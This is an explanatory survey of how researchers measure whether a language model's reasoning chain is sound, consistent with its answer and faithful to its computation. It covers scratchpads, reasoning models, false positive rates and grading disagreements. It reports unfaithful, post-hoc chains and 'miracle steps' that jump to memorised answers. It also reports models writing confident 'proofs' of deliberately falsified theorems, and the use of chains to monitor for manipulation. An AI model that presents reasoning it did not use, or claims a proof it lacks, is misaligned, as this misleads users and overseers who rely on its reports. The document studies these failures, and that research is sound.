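# Measuring Whether a Language Model's Reasoning Chain Matches Its Answer

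## Reasoning chains, answers and the proportions that relate them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on everything before it. It can answer a question immediately or first write out some steps, which are called its reasoning chain or chain of thought. Benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, mostly score the final answer. The steps can also be judged on whether they are correct, whether the answer follows from them, and whether they influenced the answer the model gave. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

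### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the training text showed the school method, in which 9 + 7 gives 6 and carry 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, so the answer is 86. They reasoned that a Transformer runs through a fixed number of layers before it outputs anything, so it cannot do more computation for a harder sum. Writing out the steps allows more computation and also lets the model store partial results in the text and refer back to them. The team trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one improved steadily with size.

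Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without training. They put a few worked examples into the prompt (eight for most of their arithmetic tests), and the model's output followed the same format. In one test question, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When the examples included steps, it generated 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then answered 9.

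Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the examples were optional by adding only "Let's think step by step" to the question. They tested an OpenAI model of the time on two sets of school word problems. On MultiArith, the added sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, which is harder, accuracy was 10.4% without it and 40.7% with it. They called the model twice, first to produce the chain and then to produce the answer. The second call took the question, the chain and a phrase like "Therefore, the answer is", but the answer did not have to follow from the chain.

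Wei and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the chain helps the model reach the right answer. In one, the model replaced the steps with a row of dots as long as the equation it needed. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. In both, the model did about as well as with no chain at all, so for those models, on those problems, it mattered that real steps came before the answer. This result is an average over many questions, so it does not show that the model relied on the steps it wrote for any particular question. Wei and colleagues called a full account of the underlying computation an open question.

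Developers include the chain when they train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which writes a long chain before it replies. OpenAI showed users a model-written summary and hid the raw chain, partly because it hoped to monitor the raw chain for signs of manipulation, provided the chain was "faithful and legible".

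DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how a comparable model was trained. The first version, R1-Zero, had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and the format was correct, not on the content of the reasoning. Over training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Under such a reward, a correct answer earns the same score whether the steps behind it are good or bad. Training still indirectly favours good steps, since bad ones usually lead to wrong answers, but not when a bad chain happens to reach the right answer.

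### Soundness, consistency and faithfulness

A chain is *sound* (called "valid" in many papers) when its steps are correct and support its conclusion. A response is *consistent* when the final answer is the one the written chain leads to, right or wrong. A chain is *faithful* when it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

The apple problem is enough to distinguish these. The table below lists six invented responses to it. The values in the fourth column are stipulated, because nobody can observe them in a real response.

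| Case | Written chain | Answer | What produced the answer | Sound | Consistent | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out | 23 − 20 = 3; 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | these steps | yes | yes | yes |
| Recalled | 23 − 20 = 3; 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | a memorised solution | yes | yes | no |
| Slip carried through | 23 − 20 = 4; 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 | these steps | no | yes | yes |
| Slips that cancel | 23 − 20 = 4; 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 | these steps | no | yes | yes |
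| Miscopied | 23 − 20 = 3; 3 + 6 = 9 | 6 | these steps, then a copying error | yes | no | in part |
| Slip on paper only | 23 − 20 = 4; 4 + 6 = 10 | 9 | a memorised solution | no | no | no |

The recalled answer is a case of post-hoc reasoning, because the model had the 9 before it wrote the first step and did not use the chain to reach it. A current model may well have memorised the problem, which has been in circulation since 2022 in one of the best-known papers in the field. The slip carried through is the reverse case, where the chain is bad but a developer can use it to find exactly where the computation went wrong. Where two slips cancel (the model wrote 4 for 3, then misread 6 as 5), the chain is faithful and the answer is right, but the reasoning is still wrong.

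Anyone who can subtract can check soundness from the problem and the steps, and checking consistency takes only the chain and the answer. But a grader can't judge faithfulness from the text alone. The worked-out and the recalled responses are identical, so a grader who sees only the text has to give them the same score, even though only one is faithful. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from editing the chain, changing the question, or examining the model's internal activity.

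Grading a chain from its text alone is not always easy. R1-Zero's chains, for example, contain false starts. In one that *DeepSeek-R1* reproduces, the model squares an equation twice, writes "Wait, wait", and goes back to the beginning. A grader has to decide whether to count mistakes that are retracted later in the chain. For o1 as released, outsiders could grade only a summary of the chain.

### Plausibility, and faithfulness as a matter of degree

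A fourth property, *plausibility*, is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and people easily mistake it for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that the field kept confusing the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the program actually reached its prediction. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that situation.

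They also describe an imaginary system that highlights words in its input as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every explanation is false by construction. So we can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by whether people work better with it.

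From this Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules for anyone evaluating faithfulness. Don't ask people to judge it, because a person who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. And don't score explanations against human-written correct ones, because a wrong output has a faithful explanation too, and it will not look like the reasoning a person would approve of. (The slip carried through is exactly this case.)

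Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates what the model did, so it loses information and must fail to match the model's computation on some inputs. Anyone who looks hard enough will find such an input. Researchers had been finding them for one explanation method after another, and Jacovi and Goldberg expected the negative results to continue indefinitely. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want a graded standard instead, one that can support the claim that a method is faithful *enough*, either for a certain model and task or for a certain region of inputs.

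They were writing before chain-of-thought prompting, mainly about methods that explain a model from outside. A reasoning chain differs because the model reads its own chain while producing the answer, so the chain can be part of the computation as well as a description of it. The argument still seems to apply, because a few hundred words cannot record everything that happens in a network with billions of parameters. The size of the gap between chain and computation has to be measured, since a model whose chains mislead on one question in a thousand is in a very different position from one whose chains mislead on half. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), for example, follows the graded approach by computing faithfulness as a continuous quantity, then looks at how it varies with answer correctness.

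### Four proportions from one table

Ignoring faithfulness for now, we can sort the responses to *N* questions into four cells by whether the answer is correct or wrong and whether the chain is sound or flawed.

| | Sound chain | Flawed chain |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | CS | CF |
| **Wrong answer** | WS | WF |

The proportions in this literature are ratios of those counts:

- answer accuracy = (CS + CF) / *N*
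- joint rate = CS / *N*
- sound-given-correct rate = CS / (CS + CF)
- false positive rate = CF / (CS + CF)

The last two add up to one, and the joint rate is answer accuracy times the sound-given-correct rate. The "false positive rate" here is CF divided by all the correct answers, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. They use "false positive rate" for CF divided by all the flawed chains, CF + WF.

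Two hypothetical models attempt the same 100 questions. Model A answers 80 correctly, 60 of them with a sound chain. Model B answers 70 correctly, 63 of them with a sound chain.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Joint rate | 60% | 63% |
| Sound-given-correct rate | 75% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 10% |

A has higher accuracy, but B does better on every other measure. A is the better choice for someone who only needs answers. If the steps will be reused, for example by a teacher looking for worked solutions, B is better because it gets both the reasoning and the answer right on more questions.

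The sound-given-correct rate can mislead when used to rank models. A model that got only two questions right, both with sound chains, would score 100%. The two models' rates are also calculated over different questions. If A got the same 70 right as B plus ten harder ones, and had flawed chains on all ten, its rate on the shared 70 would be 60 out of 70, or 86%, and most of B's lead would disappear. The joint rate avoids both problems because its denominator is always the full question set.

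In an early check for false positives, Wei and colleagues read 50 chains behind correct GSM8K answers and found two that had reached the answer by coincidence, a rate of 4%. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to nearly 14%. Later graders have worked with more data and harder problems.

The structure of a question can also put a chain in the CF cell, without any coincidence. *LogiNumSynth* (2025), which generates synthetic problems that mix logic and arithmetic, describes a model that computed 26,047 where the correct value was 25,913. A later step took the smaller of −69 and a large positive number built from that value, so the result was −69 despite the mistake. Questions like this will hide the same kind of mistake in any model's reasoning.

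The WS cell holds responses with a sound chain and a wrong answer. In mathematics, where correct steps lead to the only correct answer, these may mostly be cases where the model departed from its own chain, as in the miscopied case, or where the marking was wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* notes that automatic checkers sometimes mark correct answers wrong, and reports a manual review of the rejected responses. Outside mathematics, the cell is more populated. When Kojima and colleagues tried their prompt on multiple-choice commonsense questions, accuracy did not improve, yet many of the chains were logically correct or had only mistakes that a person could understand. In some cases the model reasoned sensibly but could not narrow the options to one.

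*Jev-ToM* (2026) measures something similar for theory of mind, meaning questions about what people believe or intend. Models pick both an answer and a supporting reason from supplied options. Llama picked the right reason with a wrong answer in 23.8% of cases, and the right answer with a wrong reason in 13.0%. Choosing a reason from a list is easier than writing a chain, so these figures do not transfer directly, but they show that the two mixed cells can both be large, and unequal. A joint rate can also hide differences between models. Jev and Luna got both parts right in 78.2% and 77.6% of cases, but 7.5% of Jev's outputs were invalid or failed, against under 0.1% of Luna's. About a third of Jev's losses were therefore unusable outputs, while Luna's were almost all wrong choices. The safest practice is to publish all four cells, plus a count of the responses that fit none of them.

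### Why two averages do not give the joint rate

Suppose a paper reports only that a model's answers were correct on 80% of questions and its chains sound on 70%. The joint rate does not follow. Write *a* for answer accuracy, *s* for overall soundness, (CS + WS) / *N*, and *j* for the joint rate. The questions with both parts right are a subset of those with a correct answer and also of those with a sound chain, so *j* is at most the smaller of *a* and *s*. The share of questions with at least one part right is *a* + *s* − *j*, which cannot exceed 1, so *j* is at least *a* + *s* − 1. Together:

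$$\max(0,\ a+s-1)\ \le\ j\ \le\ \min(a,\ s)$$

For *a* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.7, the joint rate lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Out of 100 questions, the low end has 50 with both parts right, 30 with only the answer right and 20 with only the chain right. The high end has 70 with both right, 10 with only the answer right and 20 with neither. The same two averages therefore allow a false positive rate anywhere from 12.5% to 37.5%. Multiplying them to get 0.56 does not determine the joint rate, because that assumes correct answers and sound chains occur independently, whereas a sound chain should make a correct answer more likely.

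Averages can even rank two models in the wrong order. In the earlier example, if all 20 of A's wrong answers came with sound chains and none of B's 30 did, overall soundness would be 80% for A and 63% for B. A would lead on both accuracy and soundness, but B would still have the higher joint rate.

How much this matters depends on the scores. When *a* and *s* add up to more than 1, the gap between the bounds is 1 minus the larger of the two. If a model gets 98% of a benchmark's answers right, the joint rate is within two points of overall soundness. The averages are most misleading in the middle of the range. Scoring the answer and the chain on the same response and counting the pairs avoids the problem. Metrics that do this are already in use under other names, such as CoT-Pass@k, which *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) audits.

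### The case for scoring the process

Grading reasoning chains takes much more work than checking answers, but Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that it is worth doing. They define reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what the search has found so far. Theoretical results on Transformers suggest that a single pass through the network cannot do this in general, because the number of layers is fixed while the search may need any number of steps. A model can get past this limit by writing out its steps. The chain is therefore the natural place to look for reasoning, and it is often the only place for the many commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot access.

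A correct answer, however, can come from recall or word association instead of reasoning. One of their examples is a multiple-choice item asking for the name of the fallacy that treats lack of evidence as proof, which only tests recall. In another, the question is where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were, and a model can pick "populated areas" from the options by word association. Familiarity can also reduce the reasoning a test requires. A model that has seen three school word problems may have to reason through the fourth, but one that has seen ten thousand may solve the next by following a familiar pattern.

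Nwadike and colleagues therefore sort claims about reasoning by the evidence behind them. Level 0 reports answers only. Level 1 also publishes the chains but does not test them. Level 2 checks every step, preferably by mechanical means such as a calculator or a proof checker, and reports two rates. Number the questions from 1 to *N*, and for each chain let *n* be the count of its steps and *g* the count of steps that pass:

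$$\mathrm{SVR}=\frac{g_1/n_1+g_2/n_2+\dots+g_N/n_N}{N}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{VSR}=\frac{\text{number of chains with } g=n}{N}$$

The step validity rate (SVR) is the average share of correct steps per chain, and the verified solution rate (VSR) is the share of chains with no incorrect steps. If every chain has ten steps and each step has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the SVR is 95% but the VSR is about 60%. A paper that reports "95% of steps correct" may therefore describe a model that makes at least one incorrect step in two of every five solutions. The VSR is closer to overall soundness than to the joint rate because its formula doesn't use the answer key.

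One objection to grading reasoning chains is that they may be unfaithful, so the grades reveal little about how the model works. Nwadike and colleagues accept that chains may be unfaithful, but argue that faithfulness should be measured and improved, and that imperfect faithfulness is no reason to go back to scoring answers. That is reasonable, but they criticise answer accuracy because memorised material inflates it, and memorisation can inflate VSR too. A model that has memorised an answer may also have memorised the solution, in which case it will write a sound chain with a perfect VSR. Their advice that benchmarks should generate fresh questions helps with this.

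The *intervention faithfulness rate*, which they recommend wherever it is feasible, also does this. It is the share of deliberate changes to a chain that shift the answer in the expected way. If we change the 3 in the apple problem to a 5, a model that works from its chain should answer 11, while the model that recalled its answer would still answer 9.

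## Human grading of the steps behind correct answers

People who know the mathematics can check each step of the solution behind a correct answer. This is slow, so samples are small, but researchers use the results to check automatic graders. Since 2022, researchers have reported false positive rates (the share of correct answers with faulty steps) from under 5% to 100%, depending mostly on how hard the problems were for the model and how strict the readers were.

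### Early readings, 2022 to 2024

Wei and colleagues had found that two of 50 correct answers to school word problems were reached by coincidence. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) used harder problems to test Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical web pages and papers. They took 100 questions from MATH, a set of school competition problems, 20 from each of its five difficulty levels. They counted a correct answer as a false positive if the reasoning was incomplete or incorrect. The false-positive rate was below 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. The average, weighted by how often the model answered correctly at each level, was 8%.

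Those rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each level had 20 correct answers and that six at the hardest level were false positives. Six out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 12% to 54%. The rise with difficulty is believable, but its size is very uncertain.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also looked at questions that Minerva rarely answered correctly. In 256 attempts per question, Minerva reached the correct answer at least once on 84.5% of MATH, but its most common answer was correct on only about 43%. On 270 questions, exactly one attempt reached the correct answer, and a different answer was more common. The team read 25 of those correct attempts and estimated that about 30% were false positives. After correcting for false positives, they lowered the 84.5% to a little over 68%.

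*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared models trained with feedback on only the final answer with models trained with feedback on each step. The models solved GSM8K word problems, and people marked the steps. The two kinds of feedback gave similar answer accuracy, but getting the steps right required either step-level feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it. In the best system, 3.4% of correct answers had errors in their steps, compared with 14.0% for the previous best.

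Two later datasets extended human grading of steps to competition problems. In *CHAMP* (2024), Mao, Kim and Zhou scored full solutions as well as final answers and marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution. Models often reached the right answer through wrong steps, so they scored lower on full solutions than on final answers. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had experts find the earliest error in 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from GSM8K to olympiads. Among solutions with a correct answer, the share with a flawed step rose from a few per cent on GSM8K to more than 40% on the hardest set.

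### Reasoning models on olympiad problems

All of those solutions came from models that predate reasoning models and their long chains. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) graded two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with rewards for correct final answers. The 146 problems with a checkable answer came from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO), the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset with problems from an online forum.

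The readers were mathematics graduate students with competition experience, and they had the official solutions. A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. Three people reviewed each label in turn. The table gives the results, with the counts of sound solutions calculated from the published percentages.

| | CMO preliminary | IMO | OpenMathReasoning | All |
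|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 59 | 31 | 56 | 146 |
| Correct answers | 52 | 13 | 52 | 117 |
| Correct and sound | 28 | 0 | 30 | 58 |
| Answer accuracy | 88.1% | 41.9% | 92.9% | 80.1% |
| Joint rate | 47.5% | 0% | 53.6% | 39.7% |
| Sound-given-correct rate | 53.8% | 0% | 57.7% | 49.6% |

The 39.7% is a share of all 146 problems. Among correct answers alone, 50.4% had flawed reasoning, not the 60% that the 39.7% might suggest. The paper's text mistakenly gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions with flaws. In its table, 57.7% is the share of correct answers with sound reasoning, which leaves 42.3% flawed.

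With 117 correct answers, the sampling error on the overall rate is

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.496\times 0.504}{117}}\approx 0.09$$

or about nine points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 41% to 59%. The claim that fewer than half of the correct answers are sound is therefore too close to call, although a rate of 80% or 90% is clearly ruled out for these models under this rule. The IMO result is the most striking and rests on the fewest cases. With no sound solutions in 13, the true rate could still be as high as 25%. These margins cover only the luck of which problems came up. They don't cover the strictness of the readers, or differences between the two models, whose results the table pools.

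A zero on the IMO problems is less surprising given that contestants earn their marks for the proof, and the answer is often the easier part. If small cases give 1, 4 and 9, a model can guess *n*² and match the answer key without any argument that the pattern continues. Guo and colleagues included "solution by guess" in the error types they gave their graders, along with circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities, calculation errors and other logical fallacies.

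### Six kinds of false positive

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a finer classification in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding it only for correct answers, and collected four responses to each of 170 competition questions. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a list of failure types. Four PhD students then read the responses, classified the false positives and revised the list. The table shows how often each of the six types occurred in the 131 cases they counted.

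| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | The model uses an operation without checking that it is allowed | It divides by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0, and the solution happens to be *x* = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method gives the right number | It cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | A few cases stand in for a proof | It tests *n* = 1, 2, 3 and declares the rule true for every *n* | 21 |
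| Miracle steps | The right result appears with no derivation | Its equation gives *x* = −827, and the next line says *x* = 73, which is correct | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The model assumes a convenient special case | It takes a triangle to be equilateral, and the largest area does occur there | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | An error has no effect on what the question asks | It finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|*x*\| | 15 |

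Among these errors, a missing check that *x* ≠ 0 would lose a student one mark, since one added line can repair the argument, but a miracle step would lose nearly all the marks because it leaves no argument to repair.

The format of a question can also make it easier for a wrong solution to reach the correct answer by coincidence. In another example from the same paper, a model calculates a probability of 9/20 when the correct value is 7/22. The question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 for both fractions.

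Mang and colleagues suspected that miracle steps come from remembered answers. To test this, they had the model answer without a reasoning chain and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of false positive. This is consistent with the model already having the answer and jumping to it when the derivation fails, which would make the chain unfaithful as well as unsound. Mang and colleagues call the link a correlation, since an easily guessed answer would produce the same pattern.

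They also trained a second copy of the model, with a reward that scored the whole solution against a marking scheme written for each problem. This cut miracle steps by 71% in an automatic count. Human readers found a smaller change overall, with false positives in about 38% of the first model's correct answers and 33% of the second's, a difference within sampling error. The change was smaller partly because the second model wrote longer solutions, and irrelevant errors became more common. Across both models, false positives made up 14% of correct answers on MATH, 41% on AIME 2024, 45% on the AMC (an easier American competition) and 53% on OlympiadBench.

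Because a 4-billion-parameter model is small, the team also tested four leading models of the time on 32 questions. Each model answered each question once, and people graded every response. The false positives were 4 of 29 correct answers for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates are not typical, because the team had picked questions that the small model had only ever got right through flawed reasoning. But they show that strong models made the same kinds of mistakes. On one question about two rectangles, all four models overlooked that the points on a line could come in more than one order.

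### Why more samples raise accuracy faster than soundness

Minerva's single hits came from a common way of using and testing models, which is to draw many attempts at each question. The measure pass@*N* counts a question as solved if any of *N* attempts has the correct answer. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt has the correct answer and *r* the chance that it has both the correct answer and a sound chain. If the attempts are independent, then

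$$\text{pass@}N = 1-(1-p)^N \qquad\qquad \text{sound pass@}N = 1-(1-r)^N$$

On an easy question, where *p* might be 60% and *r* 57%, both chances approach 100% after a few attempts. On a hard question, one attempt in 100 might reach the right answer and one in 1,000 might reach it by sound reasoning. Those chances differ by less than a percentage point on a single attempt, but after 256 attempts the model has a 92% chance of at least one correct answer and only a 23% chance of at least one sound solution. Extra attempts mostly add hard questions to the set counted as solved, and false positives are most common on hard questions.

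With enough attempts, guessing alone can often produce a correct answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time, and 1,024 would 64% of the time. Models guess much better than chance, as the test without a chain showed.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, checked the effect with human readers. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models, none of them reasoning models with long chains, on MATH, AIME and an olympiad set. Automatic accuracy and manual accuracy (the joint rate) both generally rose with the number of attempts, but a gap remained at every setting, whether the method sampled whole solutions or searched step by step. False positives were more common on harder benchmarks, and their rate did not depend on model size alone. On AIME,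 a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher rate than a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical model because it skipped steps and made logical errors more often.

Their most useful comparison is between pass@*N* and best-of-*N*, where a separate reward model picks one of the *N* attempts to submit. Pass@*N* on AIME was far above best-of-*N* under automatic marking, which suggests that the model often finds the solution but the reward model fails to pick it, and that a better reward model would bring a large gain. The difference was much smaller when people read the solutions. Many of the correct answers that the reward model had passed over came with bad reasoning, so even a perfect reward model could not have found a sound solution among them.

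The same problem affects training data. Developers often generate many solutions, keep those with the right answer and train on them. On hard problems, the solutions they keep include false positives, and Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained on these false positives learns answers more than methods.

### Where the best models stand in 2026

Proof competitions give the best recent evidence because graders mark the argument. A proof earns full marks only if its conclusion is right and its steps are sound, so the share of full marks serves as the joint rate.

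Scores have risen quickly. The best model released before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on it. That summer, the models tested in *MathArena* (2025), a project that runs models on new competitions, scored below 40% on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but two unreleased or specialised systems scored 35 out of 42 points. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while Google DeepMind's result was officially certified.

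*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project, covers the 2026 USAMO. A jury of three language models graded the proofs, then the team manually reviewed all of them. The table compares those scores with the same models' averages on competitions where only the final answer counts.

| Model | Final-answer competitions | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
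| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% |

The two columns cover different problems, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a false positive rate. The final-answer column also includes a set chosen because earlier models had failed on it, which is one reason the top two models do better on proofs. Still, the change in ranking is informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 on answers but trailed it by 21 points on proofs. The USAMO has only six problems, too few to rank models finely, as the paper acknowledges, but a 50-point gap in proof scores between models with similar answer scores is hard to attribute to luck.

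Results from the IMO in July 2026 were similar. For *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) ran five models on the six problems, first in each developer's own agent software and then in AutoFyn, a system they built that works in repeated rounds of attempts and checks. A proof got 7 points only if it was complete, and 0 if any step the argument depended on was unproved. A different model audited each proof, and three past medallists reviewed the audits.

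Running in their developers' own software, Claude Fable 5 scored the full 42 points and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 28.0, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 23.3 and GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7. AutoFyn raised every score except Claude Fable 5's, which was already at the maximum, but the three weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. The company behind AutoFyn ran the comparison, so the gains deserve more caution than the overall pattern of results.

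The Chinese company RedNote (also known as Xiaohongshu) reported a perfect score too (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), RedNote said that the IMO's organisers had graded its solutions, and another Chinese company, Huawei, also announced a perfect score. Seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores.

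Results vary more in university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading proofs by five models from late 2025 on 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows small gaps in the exposition. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 86.4% of problems and GPT-5 Pro on 76.8%.

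Pass rates varied widely by field. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 100% pass rate in differential equations, where proofs often follow a standard method, but only 27.3% in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had a 9.1% pass rate in combinatorics. These percentages match 3 and 1 out of 11, so the combinatorics results may be based on only 11 problems.

The gap has nearly closed for the strongest models on olympiad problems when the task is to write a proof. The false positive rate can't exceed one minus the joint rate, so a model that earns 98% of the marks for full solutions can have very few correct answers with bad reasoning on those problems. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produced no sound solutions to IMO problems in 2025, so the bound didn't limit their false positive rate.

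The gap remains wide for models just below the best, and in fields such as combinatorics it was still wide for some leading models of late 2025. The competition scores are also limited evidence about ordinary use, because a model that can write a complete proof when asked for one may still guess from a pattern when the question asks only for a number. None of these 2026 results measure that, since the readers graded proofs, not the reasoning behind short answers. The 32-question test by Mang and colleagues did measure it, on models from 2025.

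Competition problems are also convenient in that the statement to prove is true. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a test in which researchers altered results from recent papers to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 either spotted the problem or admitted that it had no proof in 72% of cases. The next best model did so in 38%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in under 5%. A language model graded the responses, but it only had to decide whether each one claimed a proof. A model that will "prove" a false theorem can presumably also write a bad proof of a true one, and a grader who checks only the conclusion would miss it.

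### What graders disagree about

Two graders can agree about every line of a solution and still label it differently if they apply different rules about what counts as a flaw. Lewkowycz and colleagues sorted the 25 Minerva answers into 11 correct solutions, 4 that were correct but skipped explanations, 4 with the right approach and a minor mistake, 4 with a wrong method, and 2 false positives on questions that depended on a diagram. Counting only the last two groups gives a false positive rate of 24%. Adding the minor mistakes raises it to 40%, and adding the missing explanations raises it to 56%. They estimated the rate at "roughly 30%", although the groups they labelled as false positives add up to 40%.

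*Omitted justification* causes the most trouble. Wang and colleagues count a solution that skips an essential step as a false positive, and Hasan and colleagues give a proof that does so zero. Gonzalez and colleagues let a proof skip any step a specialist would find trivial. The stricter rules make a terse model look worse than it is. Mang and colleagues suspected that this happened to o4-mini, whose solutions were often too short to assess.

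A skipped step can also hide a false one. One of the Minerva answers filed as correct but unexplained was for the product

$$\sin(\arcsin 0.4+\arcsin 0.5)\cdot\sin(\arcsin 0.5-\arcsin 0.4)$$

The model replaced the first factor with 0.9 and the second with 0.1. Both values are wrong, because arcsines can't be added and subtracted like ordinary numbers. Their product, 0.09, is right only because the true expression simplifies to 0.5² − 0.4², which equals (0.5 + 0.4)(0.5 − 0.4). The graders appear to have mistaken this coincidence for a shortcut. Readers who already know the answer is correct may give the steps the benefit of the doubt.

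Researchers also differ on how to grade *harmless slips*. Wang and colleagues allowed their readers to ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. Mang and colleagues gave such errors their own category. In one of their examples, the model correctly proves that a transformation undoes itself when applied twice, and draws the right conclusion. It then runs an unnecessary check and writes one coordinate as 1 instead of 3. Mang and colleagues count this as a false positive, though the derivation before the check is complete. It would presumably also fail under the rule of Guo and colleagues, since one step does not follow. That may be the right verdict for someone collecting worked solutions, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could solve the problem.

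*Errors that the model later corrects* matter most for reasoning models, whose chains contain many of them. Mang and colleagues instruct their automatic judge to excuse a line such as "1+1=3 wait, 1+1=2". If graders applied literally a rule that every step must follow from the previous ones, they would fail any chain with a false start. Graders in proof competitions rarely have to decide whether to excuse corrected errors, because they see a finished write-up. A high score there shows that the final argument is sound, but the graders have not checked the long chain that came before it.

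Studies also handle the remaining disagreements differently. Gonzalez and colleagues gave each problem to two independent experts where they could, and to a third when those two disagreed. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues dropped solutions their annotators could not agree on. This makes the labels cleaner but probably removes borderline solutions, so the resulting rates describe the clearer cases.

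## Automatic grading of steps, and how graders distort the proportion

People can read a few hundred solutions step by step, but a developer who wants to compare twenty models, or follow one through training, may have hundreds of thousands. Most studies therefore use a program to grade the steps. Some programs check each step exactly. These are the most reliable, but they work on the fewest problems. Others are models trained to score steps, or general language models prompted to act as judges. With these, the reported false positive rate reflects the grader's mistakes as well as the reasoning model's.

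### Exact checkers

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures. For example, a model might be told that every wumpus is a yumpus, that no yumpus is red and that Max is a wumpus, then asked whether Max is red. A program generates the puzzles from logical formulas, in sentences simple enough that a second program can translate each line of a model's chain into logic and check whether it follows. The GPT-3 models of the time mostly made valid individual steps, but they had trouble planning when several valid steps were available and only some led to the answer.

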